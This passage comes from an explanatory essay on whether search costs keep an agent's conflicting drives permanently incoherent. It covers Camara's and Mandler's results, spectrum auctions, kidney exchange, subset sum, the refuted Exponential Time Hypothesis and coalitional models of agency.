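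Camara proves that no rational, tractable rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best value for this objective as the number of decisions grows. The links in a tractable utility function are sparse enough to leave a large set of decisions with no links between them. Within that set, the agent has to ignore how the payments coincide, so it does poorly on a menu like the one above. The proof assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves NP-complete problems, even with advice. It uses a step from the theorem that relied on the refuted hypothesis, but needs only the weaker version of that theorem.

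The greedy method gives each decision absolute priority over later ones, so it would accept any later loss for the smallest immediate gain. No continuous utility function allows this. Even without the continuity requirement, some good methods would still be incoherent. An agent could run a coherent rule and the greedy method on the same menu, then choose the better result. This combined method is never worse than the coherent rule, is sometimes better, and still guarantees half of the best value. But it may prefer one lottery to another on one menu and reverse that preference on the next, which violates a basic requirement for having a utility function.

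This undermines the claim that incoherence is always a loss. The usual argument is that an incoherent agent could do at least as well, and sometimes better, by maximising a suitable utility function. That is true here for an agent with unlimited computing power, because it could maximise the average square root directly. But a bounded agent has to choose among methods it can run. For the objectives in Camara's theorem, every coherent method it can run has an incoherent alternative that never does worse and sometimes does better. Drives that had agreed on such an objective would have good reason to sign a contract for the incoherent method.

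The result doesn't show that incoherence is usually an advantage. If the objective is a sum of separate functions, a coherent agent can maximise it exactly. The guarantees concern the worst menu, and a coherent rule may do well on the menus that an agent usually meets. The model also includes no one who tries to exploit the agent. A trader who knew that the agent's preferences changed from menu to menu might be able to offer it a series of deals that took back its gains.

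### Coherence as the quickest way to compare options

Mandler (2009), in *Rationality and the speed of decision-making*, argues the opposite, that rational preferences allow the quickest decisions. Mandler calls preferences rational if they are complete and transitive, so that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The agents compare two options by going through an ordered list of criteria and stopping at the first one that ranks them.

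Suppose each criterion can only divide the options into a better group and a worse group. Someone choosing among eight restaurants might first ask whether a restaurant is within walking distance, then whether it is quiet, and finally whether it is cheap. If each combination of answers fits exactly one restaurant, these three criteria rank all eight, whereas two would separate them into only four groups. With ten criteria, the person could rank 1,024 restaurants.

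This kind of list can't represent circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, any criterion that separates the three options must put two in the same group. The third beats one of those two and loses to the other, so the criterion gets at least one comparison wrong. To represent such a cycle, the agent needs criteria that make finer distinctions.

Mandler's *Rational agents are the quickest* shows that rational preferences always come from a list with the smallest possible number of criteria, whatever limit applies to how finely each criterion can discriminate. For any irrational preferences, there is at least one limit under which no such list produces them.

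Mandler measures effort only by the number of criteria an agent uses. The model leaves out the work of devising and applying each criterion and of finding the options. For joint plans with 60 yes-or-no features, 60 criteria are enough to rank every plan, but the first must separate the better half of the plans from the worse half. If the features interact, finding that dividing line could mean evaluating a billion billion plans.

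Mandler's result is therefore compatible with Camara's, because Mandler's is about comparing two given plans, while Camara's hard problems arise when an agent must pick the best combination from a huge menu.

The restaurant example is also a case of narrow bracketing. Giving a restaurant 4 points for being within walking distance, 2 for being quiet and 1 for being cheap produces the same ranking as the list of criteria. This utility function is a sum of separate terms, so an agent that could choose the three features independently could easily find the best combination. Coherence is quick here partly because the preferences are simple.

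### Conflict by design

Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger found in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* (2006) that when a system has limited resources for making decisions, the best possible design can contain components that act like selfish agents in conflict with one another. They analysed systems that turn information about the surroundings into behaviour. A single standard of success applies to the whole system, as it would if natural selection acted only on the whole animal. Mandler's argument, by contrast, might suggest that an efficient designer would build an agent without conflicting drives.

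A small invented example shows how this can happen. An animal must decide whether to leave its burrow. The food outside and the danger are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Going out is worth the food minus the danger, and staying in is worth 0. An animal that could compare the two numbers would go out whenever the food exceeded the danger, and would gain 0.63 on average.

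Suppose the animal has only two detectors, each of which sends yes or no. The best average it can achieve is 0.56. In one design that achieves this, the food detector sends yes if there is any food, and the danger detector sends yes unless the danger is at its highest. The animal goes out only if both send yes. The only mistake that lowers its average is going out when the food is 1 and the danger is 2.

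The food detector behaves like a drive to get food whatever the risk, and the danger detector like a drive to stay safe however much food is available. When the food is 1 and the danger is 3, they pull in opposite directions. The animal benefits from having both, because the average would fall to 0.38 if either detector controlled it alone. An observer could also describe the detectors as partners with the same goal, each able to sense only half of the situation. Whether they count as conflicting drives depends partly on how the observer assigns preferences to them.

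The animal is coherent despite the conflict, because everything it does fits a utility function that makes going out worthwhile whenever there is some food and the danger is below 3. A contract to go out only when the food exceeds the danger would raise its average to 0.63, but the animal lacks the machinery to carry out such a contract.

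## What worst-case hardness says about the problems an agent meets

Hardness proofs describe the worst case, but an agent only has to solve the problems it meets. If those are small or regular, it may find good contracts quickly.

### Hard problems of modest size

Some problems are small enough to solve despite their worst-case hardness. In the swap between drives A and B, a deal required some of B's blocks to add up to an exact total. With 60 blocks, the agent can split them into two sets of 30, list the 1.07 billion totals each set can make, and look for a total from each list that add up to the target, instead of trying every bundle. Making both lists takes about 36 minutes at a million totals a second. With B's original blocks, the 3 and the 5 make 0, 3, 5 or 8, and the 8 and the 13 make 0, 8, 13 or 21, so no pair of totals adds up to 7.

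The running time of some exponential methods also grows slowly. Choosing package requests that fill every hour exactly once is NP-complete, but *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (Chen, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) cites a method that solves an equivalent problem in time that grows roughly as 1.1674^*r* for *r* requests. Ignoring a polynomial factor, that is about 5 million steps for 100 requests and 4 × 10^33 for 500.

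The grid of hours and days, which made it hard to plan for rest and curiosity together, is manageable for a single week. Suppose the week has seven days of 16 waking hours, with ten possible activities for each hour. The agent can fill in the first hour of every day, then the second hour of every day, and so on, remembering only the last seven entries. This takes about 11 billion steps, or about three hours at a million steps per second. For a plan with many more hours and many more days, the same method would take too long.

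### Repacking television stations

Larger problems can also be manageable with a method designed for them. In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission bought licences back from television stations to sell the spectrum for wireless internet. A station that declined an offer stayed on the air, so before each offer the Commission had to check whether that station would fit into the remaining channels alongside the others that were staying. Stations that interfere with each other can't share a channel, so the check is graph colouring, an NP-complete problem in which linked points must get different colours.

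According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, each round of the auction involved thousands of these checks, with a minute allowed for each. Standard solvers ran out of time too often. A team led by Kevin Leyton-Brown used the structure of this particular problem and reused work from earlier, closely related checks. Its solver handled more than 99 per cent of the relevant cases in under a minute.

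*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017) gives a slightly lower figure, more than 95 per cent, for simulated auctions with a short time limit. The solver ran eight algorithms in parallel, selected and tuned on earlier simulations. In a restricted setting, the simulated auction came close to the best possible allocation. At national scale, it did much better than the alternatives, but that comparison doesn't measure how far it fell short of the best. The real auction raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters.

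The auction could also tolerate unanswered checks. If a station wouldn't fit, its price stopped falling, and an auctioneer can treat an unanswered check the same way. The auctioneer may then pay a station more than necessary, but is never left with stations that don't fit. Drives have a similar fallback, since they keep the status quo if they can't find a contract in time.

### Kidney exchange

Kidney exchange is closer to trade among drives because neither uses money. A patient and a willing but incompatible donor join a pool as a pair. The organisers look for cycles of pairs in which each donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient.

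If cycles can be of any length, it is easy to maximise the number of transplants. The organisers match every donor to one patient and every patient to one donor, and a donor matched to their own patient stays out. These matches always form cycles. A limit of two pairs per cycle is also easy to handle, because the task is then to match pairs with each other. With a limit of three, the task is to choose compatible packages of two or three pairs each, which is NP-hard.

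The limit can also prevent transplants. Suppose five pairs form a ring in which each donor suits only the next pair's patient. Without a limit, all five patients receive a kidney, but with a limit of three, none do.

A kidney donor might back out once their own patient has a kidney, so surgeons carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time. Hospitals limit the length of cycles because even a cycle of three pairs needs six operations. The computational difficulty therefore arises because donors' promises can't be enforced. In the thought experiment, contracts are self-enforcing, so drives that held one item each could use cycles of any length, and their problem would be computationally easy.

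Computers solve the limited version in practice too. In 2007, David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm proved that it is NP-hard and presented an exact method that could handle simulated pools of 10,000 patients. Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, compared the computing times of 49 methods on 4,320 realistic test pools.

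Many programmes also use chains, which begin with a donor who has no patient in the pool. The operations in a chain needn't be simultaneous, so a long chain gives more donors a chance to back out. In experiments for *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026), limiting chains to ten links reduced their average length from 4.2 to 3.6 but barely changed how the chances of a match were distributed across the pool.

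### Why designed markets may be kinder

People who design a market can choose a problem they know how to solve. The Commission's format turned a vast allocation problem into a long series of yes-or-no checks, and an auctioneer can restrict the packages that bidders may request. If nobody could work out a market's result, its organisers would probably change the rules or abandon it. The markets that survive are therefore a biased sample of hard problems, weighted toward those that people can solve.

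The organisers also start with a clear description of the problem. A kidney programme can test which donors suit which patients, and the Commission knew which stations would interfere with each other. But an agent may have to discover its options and how its drives value them before it can optimise.

The success rates also leave out the effort of building the solver, which Leyton-Brown's team could spread over a huge number of similar checks. For an agent, working out a good method is part of the effort of searching, unless evolution, training or a designer has already done it. A person who plans similar evenings every week can reuse old plans, much as the repacking solver reused old work, but will have few to draw on after moving to a new city with new friends and working hours.

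### Typical sums

In the subset-sum problem, typical cases can differ greatly from the worst ones. *Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time* (2026) gives the example of eight numbers, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11, which add up to 70 and whose subsets can make every whole number from 13 to 57. If drive B held blocks with these values, it could exactly match any whole-number amount it was asked for in that range. Random numbers tend to behave this way when they are small and plentiful. But exceptions are easy to build. If every block had an even value, for example, B could never offer an odd total.

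When the values have many digits, the totals are too sparse to fill the range, so the agent has to search. Here too, random cases are easier than the worst ones. The table ignores constants and smaller factors and assumes a million steps a second.

| Method | Growth for *n* blocks | Time for 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Try every bundle | 2^*n* | about 4 × 10^16 years |
| Split the blocks into two halves (1974) | 2^(*n*/2) | 36 years |
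| OpenAI's method (October 2026) | 2^(0.49*n*) | 18 years |
| Best method for random inputs | 2^(0.283*n*) | under 6 minutes |

*Faster Exact Algorithms for Equal-Subset-Sum* (2026) gives the figure for random inputs. In July 2026, it still described whether the worst-case exponent could be lowered below *n*/2 as a long-standing open question. OpenAI answered that question in October. Li and Ye (2026) answered it independently in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, but their method lowers the exponent by only *n*/450,000, which halves the work once there are 450,000 blocks.

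Typical inputs can still be hard under an unfavourable distribution, as some of the communication bounds and the cryptographic evidence about PPAD already indicated. *Average-Case Hardness of the Subset Sum Problem in Groups of Units* (2026) studies a variant in which one multiplies the chosen numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Whoever sets the problem starts from a hidden solution, so one always exists. But a method that usually found it quickly would also solve the worst cases of a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on such lattice problems being hard. The result doesn't apply directly to drives, which add values instead of multiplying them. But it does mean that an agent could know a deal exists, face a typical case, and still have no practical way to find the deal.

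### The trades that are left

Even if most trades are easy to find, the ones an agent hasn't made will tend to be difficult to find, because its drives make the trades they can find.

Random versions of the logic puzzles used in hardness proofs suggest how this could happen. Suppose a puzzle has 100 letters, and each condition involves three of them, chosen at random. A random setting of the letters meets each condition with probability 7/8.

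| Conditions | Average number of solutions |
|---|---|
| 200 | 3 billion billion |
| 426 | 250,000 |
| 600 | 0.00002 |

Solutions are plentiful and usually easy to find with 200 conditions, but almost never exist with 600. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) puts the change at about 4.26 conditions per letter, which is 426 conditions here. The average number of solutions is misleading at that point, because a few puzzles have an enormous number and many have none. Standard solvers tend to take longest on puzzles near this boundary.

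Something similar may happen to drives as they trade. Each contract becomes the new status quo, so the next one has to leave every drive at least as well off as the last one did, and this requirement gets stricter with every improvement. An agent could start where good deals are plentiful and move towards the boundary, where it is hard to tell whether any deal is left. This is only an analogy, since contracts between drives aren't random puzzles, but it is a reason not to assume the last trades will be as easy to find as the first.

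Small failure rates also add up over many problems. Camara's program finds the best option 99 per cent of the time. If its failures are independent, it has a 37 per cent chance of finding the best option in all of 100 problems.

### The refuted hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out polynomial time but not, for example, a method that takes 2^√*n* steps for *n* yes-or-no choices, which is only 1,024 steps for 100 choices. To rule out such methods, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* above 0, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on some 3-SAT problems with *n* variables.

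In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic reports that one of its internal Claude models found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later. The running time is

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the puzzle. The "O" hides a constant factor in the exponent. As *n* grows, this exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of *n*, which is what the hypothesis said couldn't happen. The algorithms also count a puzzle's solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any.

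Dias and Lima explain one version of OpenAI's method using a puzzle with two conditions, "p or q" and "q or r". Five of the eight ways to set p, q and r meet both. If the conditions shared no letter, one could count the solutions to each and multiply, but both contain q. The method therefore replaces q in the second condition with a blend of (1 − *T*) parts q and *T* parts r.

When *T* is 1, the second condition involves only r, so the puzzle splits into two separate parts. Three settings of p and q meet the first condition and one setting of r meets the second, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. For other values of *T*, the same calculation gives the straight line 5 − 2*T*. The method can find the line's value and slope at *T* = 1, then follow it back to *T* = 0, where its value is the true count of 5. For large puzzles, the line becomes a more complicated curve, which the method reconstructs from several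 values of *T* at which the puzzle nearly splits into small pieces.

No real agent could benefit from this, because the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search below Szeider's threshold of 2^131071 variables and clauses (the letters and conditions). For the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. Dias and Lima found that, if the number of clauses per variable is bounded, the proof for the faster version guarantees no gain over exhaustive search until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

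### What the refutation changes

Many results that set a precise minimum running time have lost their support. One example concerns finding *k* mutually linked points in a network of *n* points. Trying every set of *k* takes about *n*^*k* steps, and according to Computational Complexity, the hypothesis implied that no method could reduce that exponent by more than a constant factor. For an agent, the linked points could be projects that are all compatible with one another. Trying every set of five from 1,000 projects would take about three months at a million sets a second, and there is now less reason to think that no method could be much faster.

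The refutation also leads to new algorithms. Chen and colleagues use it to show that the work needed to choose requests that fill every hour exactly once grows more slowly than any fixed exponential in the number of requests. They rewrite the problem as two logic puzzles, each with at most twice as many letters as there are requests, then count the solutions to each and subtract one count from the other. Related techniques can handle weights that are fairly small whole numbers, but Chen and colleagues don't claim the same for weights with arbitrarily many digits.

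The refutation doesn't affect NP-hardness proofs or the lower bounds on communication, because neither relies on the hypothesis. It also doesn't speed up subset sum because, as Computational Complexity explains, rewriting a subset-sum problem as 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no advantage. The improvements that OpenAI and Li and Ye made to subset sum in the same month came from separate work, and their methods still take exponential time.

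### Rebuilding the lower bounds

Most of the lost results have close substitutes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, November 2026) proposed basing them on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It states that for any constant ε above 0, no method can solve every logic puzzle of length *L* in 2^(*L*^(1−ε)) steps when conditions may name any number of letters. The new algorithms are consistent with this because, for large *n*, their exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of *n* but larger than *n* raised to any fixed power below 1, such as *n*^0.99.

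Brunner and colleagues prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to a hypothesis about 3-SAT and the number of letters, which makes it easy to apply to existing proofs. Suppose a known proof gives a fast way to rewrite every 3-SAT puzzle of size *s* as an instance of another problem with size about *s*^*b*. Then, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no method solves that problem's instances of size *N* in only 2^(*N*^(1/*b*−ε)) steps.

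The standard way to rewrite 3-SAT as subset sum needs a number of blocks proportional to *s*, so *b* is 1. The old hypothesis implied that subset sum with *n* blocks takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c*. The new one still rules out solving it in 2^(*n*^0.99) steps, and with 1,000 blocks, *n*^0.99 is about 933. For many problems on flat networks, *b* is 2, and the new hypothesis lowers the exponent in the bound from about √*n* to slightly less.

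The substitutes can't separate an exponent of *k* from one of *k* log *k*, which the old hypothesis could do for certain problems. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers several results from another assumption, the conjecture that no method can find *k* mutually linked points in time polynomial in the size of the network, with an exponent that stays the same however large *k* is.

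All these assumptions could also turn out to be false, and Brunner and colleagues list weaker ones that could replace them. The alternative is to prove lower bounds without unproven assumptions. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), current techniques are far from achieving this for general computers, so researchers prove such bounds for restricted kinds of computation.

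## Whether the shortfall is permanent

An agent that misses good trades this year may find them next year, so a slow search doesn't by itself keep the agent incoherent for ever. The strongest argument that it will never catch up has four premises:

1. New opportunities for trade among the drives keep arising.
2. Finding another trade eventually costs more than it yields, while some trades are still left.
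3. The agent can't reuse past searches cheaply enough to close the gap.
4. The remaining gap shows up as incoherent choice and not only as waste.

If the first three premises are true, some waste is permanent. The conclusion that the agent will never behave as though it had a single utility function also requires the fourth premise.

### When drives change

Leaving lotteries aside, if the drives and the list of joint plans are fixed, the trades must eventually run out, as they did in the earlier sequences of deals. This may take longer than any real agent has, but the shortfall can only shrink in the meantime.

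But drives may change as the agent learns. Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven, but who comes to think that neither souls nor heaven exist. The believer has to drop the goal or replace it with something similar, such as avoiding torture while alive. If their other drives had given up Friday dinners for the sake of the soul, that trade no longer benefits any of the drives.

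Drives may also depend on the situation. A person can reach different conclusions about the same choice at work and at home because each place brings out different drives. The forum post *Compromising with Compulsion* argues that time pressure encourages this. Someone facing an enemy or trying to impress a potential partner has no time to work out a response, so the mind recognises the kind of situation and switches to a ready-made strategy. These strategies can contradict one another, so they behave much like different agents.

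Even when the available trades depend on the situation, new ones keep arising only if the agent meets new kinds of situation or its drives change in familiar ones. If the same 20 situations keep recurring, a contract can specify what to do in each, so the problem doesn't change.

Even a change in the drives may not create a trade. In the evening example, suppose the drives have a contract to watch the documentary, and then one of them stops favoring the documentary.

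| Plan | Rest | Curiosity | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary, original values | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Documentary, if company goes off it | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Documentary, if rest goes off it | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Early night (60%) or lecture (40%) | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

If the documentary loses value for company, all three drives gain by switching to the lottery in the last row. If it loses value for rest instead, no plan or lottery would help one drive without hurting another, and rest is left with a contract that gives it less than the 4 it would get from the sofa.

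Small changes may not affect whether the drives can all benefit from acting together. Lee and colleagues model drives as probability distributions and prove that if a composite can be split into members who all strictly benefit, so can any composite close enough to it. Changes therefore have to build up before they rule out every such split, though the agent may need a different split before then.

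### A simple model of the gap

Suppose there are *G* undiscovered trades, all equally valuable. Each month the agent finds a fraction *f* of them, and then *a* new ones appear. The number outstanding becomes

(1 − *f*)*G* + *a*.

If no new trades appear, the gap shrinks towards zero. If the number of new trades each month, *a*, is constant, the gap settles at *a*/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of outstanding trades the agent finds each month. At that point, the agent finds trades as fast as they appear. For example, if ten new trades appear each month and the agent finds a fifth of those outstanding, the gap settles at 50. The table shows what happens if the agent starts with 100 trades to find and each month finds a fifth of those within its compute budget.

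| New trades | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten a month | 53 | 50 | 50 |
| Ten a month, two of them too costly to find | 68 | 112 | 280 |
| The same, but 5% of the costly ones lapse each month | 63 | 74 | 80 |
| Ten in the first month, rising by 1% a month | 57 | 68 | 157 |

In the second row, the agent finds each trade after five searches on average, but about 50 are always outstanding. A gap can therefore be permanent even if the agent eventually makes every trade in it.

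Assuming that the agent finds a fixed fraction of the trades is generous when the gap is large, because an agent that can examine only a limited number of plans a month may find only a limited number of trades. If it could find at most eight trades a month while ten appeared, the gap would grow by at least two trades a month.

### When another trade is worth finding

Whether a trade is worth finding depends partly on how long it will last. The agent searches once, but a better weekly routine benefits it every week. Suppose a trade adds 1 a week to the weighted sum of the drives' utilities, and each week there is a 5 per cent chance that some change ends it. The trade will last 20 weeks on average, so a search that lowers that sum by 50 isn't worthwhile. If the chance were 1 per cent, the trade would last 100 weeks on average, and the same search would be worthwhile.

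If nothing ever changed, an agent that lived forever and didn't mind waiting would eventually gain enough from a trade to make up for the computation used in any finite search for it. The premise that the last trades aren't worth finding therefore depends partly on new ones continuing to arise. The changes that create new trades also shorten the time that old ones stay beneficial. A short life or a strong preference for early rewards similarly limits what the agent gains from a trade.

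The computation needed to find trades can also fall. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* points out that, besides maximising its reward within its current limits, an agent can learn to reduce those limits, which may be worth some loss of reward now. In the simple model, someone who became better at planning would find a larger fraction of the trades each month.

Outside help could have the same effect. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements between people. Software that helps someone plan their week could also make deals among that person's drives easier to find. Faster computation helps much less if the agent has to search exhaustively. Computing a thousand times faster would let it handle only about ten more yes-or-no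 features in the same time.

### One agreement instead of many

The drives don't have to negotiate every trade separately. If they agree on weights once, they can use them to settle later conflicts.

For example, suppose the drives for rest and company share one free evening a week. Each week the evening is worth 2 to one of them, chosen at random, and 1 to the other. If they take turns, each averages 0.75 a week. If they agree once to equal weights, the evening goes to whichever would get more from it, and each averages 1 without a long series of swaps.

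The agreement is risky if the drives can change. If the drive for company came to get 2 from every evening and the drive for rest only 1, equal weights would give every evening to company. Rest would then get nothing, compared with 0.5 a week from taking turns. If this change would happen either immediately after the agreement or never, rest should agree only if the probability of the change is below one third. The drives therefore need some idea of the plans the weights will lead to before they agree on them, though a rough forecast may be enough.

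Even with agreed weights, the agent must also find the highest-scoring plan each time its options change, which can be NP-hard. Old solutions can help if the new problem resembles earlier ones, as they did for the solver that repacked television stations, but the weights alone don't make an unfamiliar problem easier to solve.

### Searching in advance

Much of the search for trades may happen before the agent starts to act. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or stochastic gradient descent (the standard way of training neural networks) could optimise an agent's preferences beforehand. The computation per agent can be small if many agents share the result. For example, if a million copies of a program use the result of a million-hour search, the search averages one hour per copy.

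Searching for trades in advance works best when the agent's problems resemble those that its designer or training covered. It may also leave some mutually beneficial trades unmade, because evolution favours agents that reproduce and training favours agents that score well, even if their drives could still gain from trading.

The best agents by these standards may still have conflicting drives, as Livnat and Pippenger found for brains with limited resources. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares agents whose decision-making modules form a hierarchy with agents whose modules are all connected to one another. It shows that the population with hierarchies grows faster in the long run, and that conflict within agents persists in evolutionary equilibrium.

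Separate drives can be useful in trained agents too. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that learned by trial and error to keep several bodily needs in balance. Agents with a separate subagent for each need satisfied their needs better overall than agents with a single learner. This result is a reason not to expect training to merge all the drives, but it isn't evidence of incoherence, because an agent can combine its subagents' preferences using fixed weights.

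An outsider could also look for trades on the drives' behalf. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a third party could earn a share of the gains by arranging contracts, and they expect most of the work to be marketing and making the benefits obvious to ordinary people. That may be true of financial products whose benefits specialists already understand. If the trade itself is hard to find, the outsider faces the same computation as the drives, and has a reason to do it only if its share of the gains is worth the effort. Its main advantage is that it may be able to use the same contract for many similar agents.

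### Efficiency after search costs

If drives stop searching because finding another trade would use up more than the trade would yield, they may be doing as well as they can. In the earlier stopping problem, the gain from each new plan was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and considering each plan took 2 off the final gain. The drives can follow different rules.

| Rule | Average gain from the accepted plan | Average cost of searching | Net gain |
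|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first plan | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Accept the first plan worth at least 80 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Accept the first plan worth at least 98 | 99 | 100 | −1 |

Drives that follow the middle rule usually miss better plans, but no other rule would give them a higher average net gain. Drives that accept the first plan fail by their own standards, because they could gain 32 more on average by searching longer. Drives that insist on a nearly perfect plan do slightly worse than if they hadn't searched at all.

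We could therefore count a change as a Pareto improvement only if it still benefits the drives after accounting for the effort of finding it, but this risks making every outcome efficient by definition. The legal scholar Calabresi defends this conclusion for societies in *The Pointlessness of Pareto*. He argues that if everyone knew about a change that would hurt nobody, they would already have made it. If they didn't know about it, their ignorance limits what is possible at the moment, just as friction limits what an engine can do. So "what is is efficient" until somebody discovers something better.

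Calabresi accepts that a discovery may leave everyone better off in retrospect, and that it can be worth paying people to look for one. But he counts the discovery as an innovation, like a better engine, rather than the removal of an inefficiency. By that standard, the drives are efficient whether the agent stays on the sofa or finds the documentary. The claim that drives reach efficiency would then be true of any agent, so it couldn't be used to predict what an agent does.

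It is also hard to distinguish the cost of making a deal from the cost of carrying it out. Schlag (2013) argues that the Chicago school of law and economics has no theory that can distinguish transaction costs from production costs, so it can't tell when economising on transaction costs improves efficiency. The same difficulty arises for drives, since an hour spent choosing a restaurant could be part of the search for an agreement or part of producing a good evening.

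Bounded optimality is a standard that doesn't count every outcome as efficient. An agent is optimal under it if it maximises its reward per unit of time within the fixed limits of its computational architecture. The agent fails if it uses a worse method than the best one it could run. Accepting the first plan is such a failure, while the middle rule is optimal if it is the best the agent can run. Ignorance of a better method can't count as one of the fixed limits, because then every agent would be optimal.

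It is therefore clearer to keep the original definition of a Pareto improvement, which ignores the computation needed to find one, and to ask separately whether the agent searched well. An agent can search as well as possible and still miss Pareto improvements.

### Waste and incoherence

Some missed trades make an agent's choices inconsistent. Suppose a person pays £20 for a taxi on Monday to save an hour's walk, but on Saturday walks for an hour to save £5. If they had walked on Monday and taken the taxi on Saturday, they would have had £15 more and the same amount of free time. Someone who knew about both journeys in advance and cared only about their total money and total free time would not have chosen as they did. But the choices are coherent if an hour is worth more to them on Monday than on Saturday.

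Trades of this kind often take little computation to find. The person only has to compare what they pay to save an hour in different situations, which means comparing 20 numbers for 20 situations. The hardest trades to find tend to be packages, such as a deal that works only if ten drives each make a particular concession, and comparing prices may not reveal them. The premise that the remaining trades take too much computation to find therefore partly conflicts with the premise that they show up as incoherence.

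An agent with agreed weights can still compare any two plans consistently when it misses a package. It may overlook a better plan on a long menu, but it will switch as soon as someone points that plan out. By the strict standard in Camara's theorems, this agent is incoherent because it doesn't always choose the best option. An observer could also reasonably describe it as having one utility function and making mistakes.

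The case for permanent incoherence is stronger if the drives have never agreed on weights. If each drive keeps its veto, the agent may be unable to rank two plans even when it knows both fully. Showing it more plans may not help, because someone also has to find a contract that would settle the conflict. The contract can be short, since only the ratios between weights matter and five drives need just four numbers, but it is hard to find four numbers that all five drives will accept.

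The computation needed to find trades can therefore make waste permanent under fairly ordinary conditions, such as when new trades keep arising and the agent's ability to find them is limited. Permanent incoherence requires more, such as drives that can't find acceptable weights, or that keep changing before they can agree on any.

### Coalitions that don't merge

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* offers other reasons to expect drives to stay separate. It describes goals that behave like subagents, understanding their situation and trying to preserve themselves. One of the agent's goals is to make its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others. An unsophisticated goal that secures influence early enough can keep it, much as a person's childhood goals may still affect what they do as an adult. Two agents that start with slightly different goals may therefore end up with very different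 ones.

On this view, an agent devoted to a single simple goal is a limiting case in which the goal of being systematic has overwhelming bargaining power. Ngo compares a coalition to the United States, which began as an agreement among states and has since balanced their rights against the benefits of central power. He calls the idea speculative and vague, and it doesn't yet predict which agents will remain coalitions.

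Most of this argument is about bargaining power and trust, which the thought experiment excludes. Ngo doubts that agreements among subagents would be binding without outside enforcement. An agent may later want to break a burdensome promise it made when it knew less. One reason to keep the promise is that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can hardly expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now.

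Search costs matter more to how a coalition organises itself. Ngo warns that letting many subagents take part in every decision can make an agent, like a company, increasingly dysfunctional. He suggests giving each subagent a clear area of responsibility or periodically reorganising the subagents. Clear responsibilities reduce the computation each decision takes, but make trades between areas easier to miss.

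The evening example counts against a possible objection that coalitions are unstable because the drives could avoid further bargaining by choosing one of themselves at random to decide everything. The winner would choose the early night, the lecture or the party, so with equal chances the drives for rest, curiosity and company would average 3, 5 and 5.67. Rest would refuse because it gets 4 from the sofa, and none of the three would do better on average than with the documentary.
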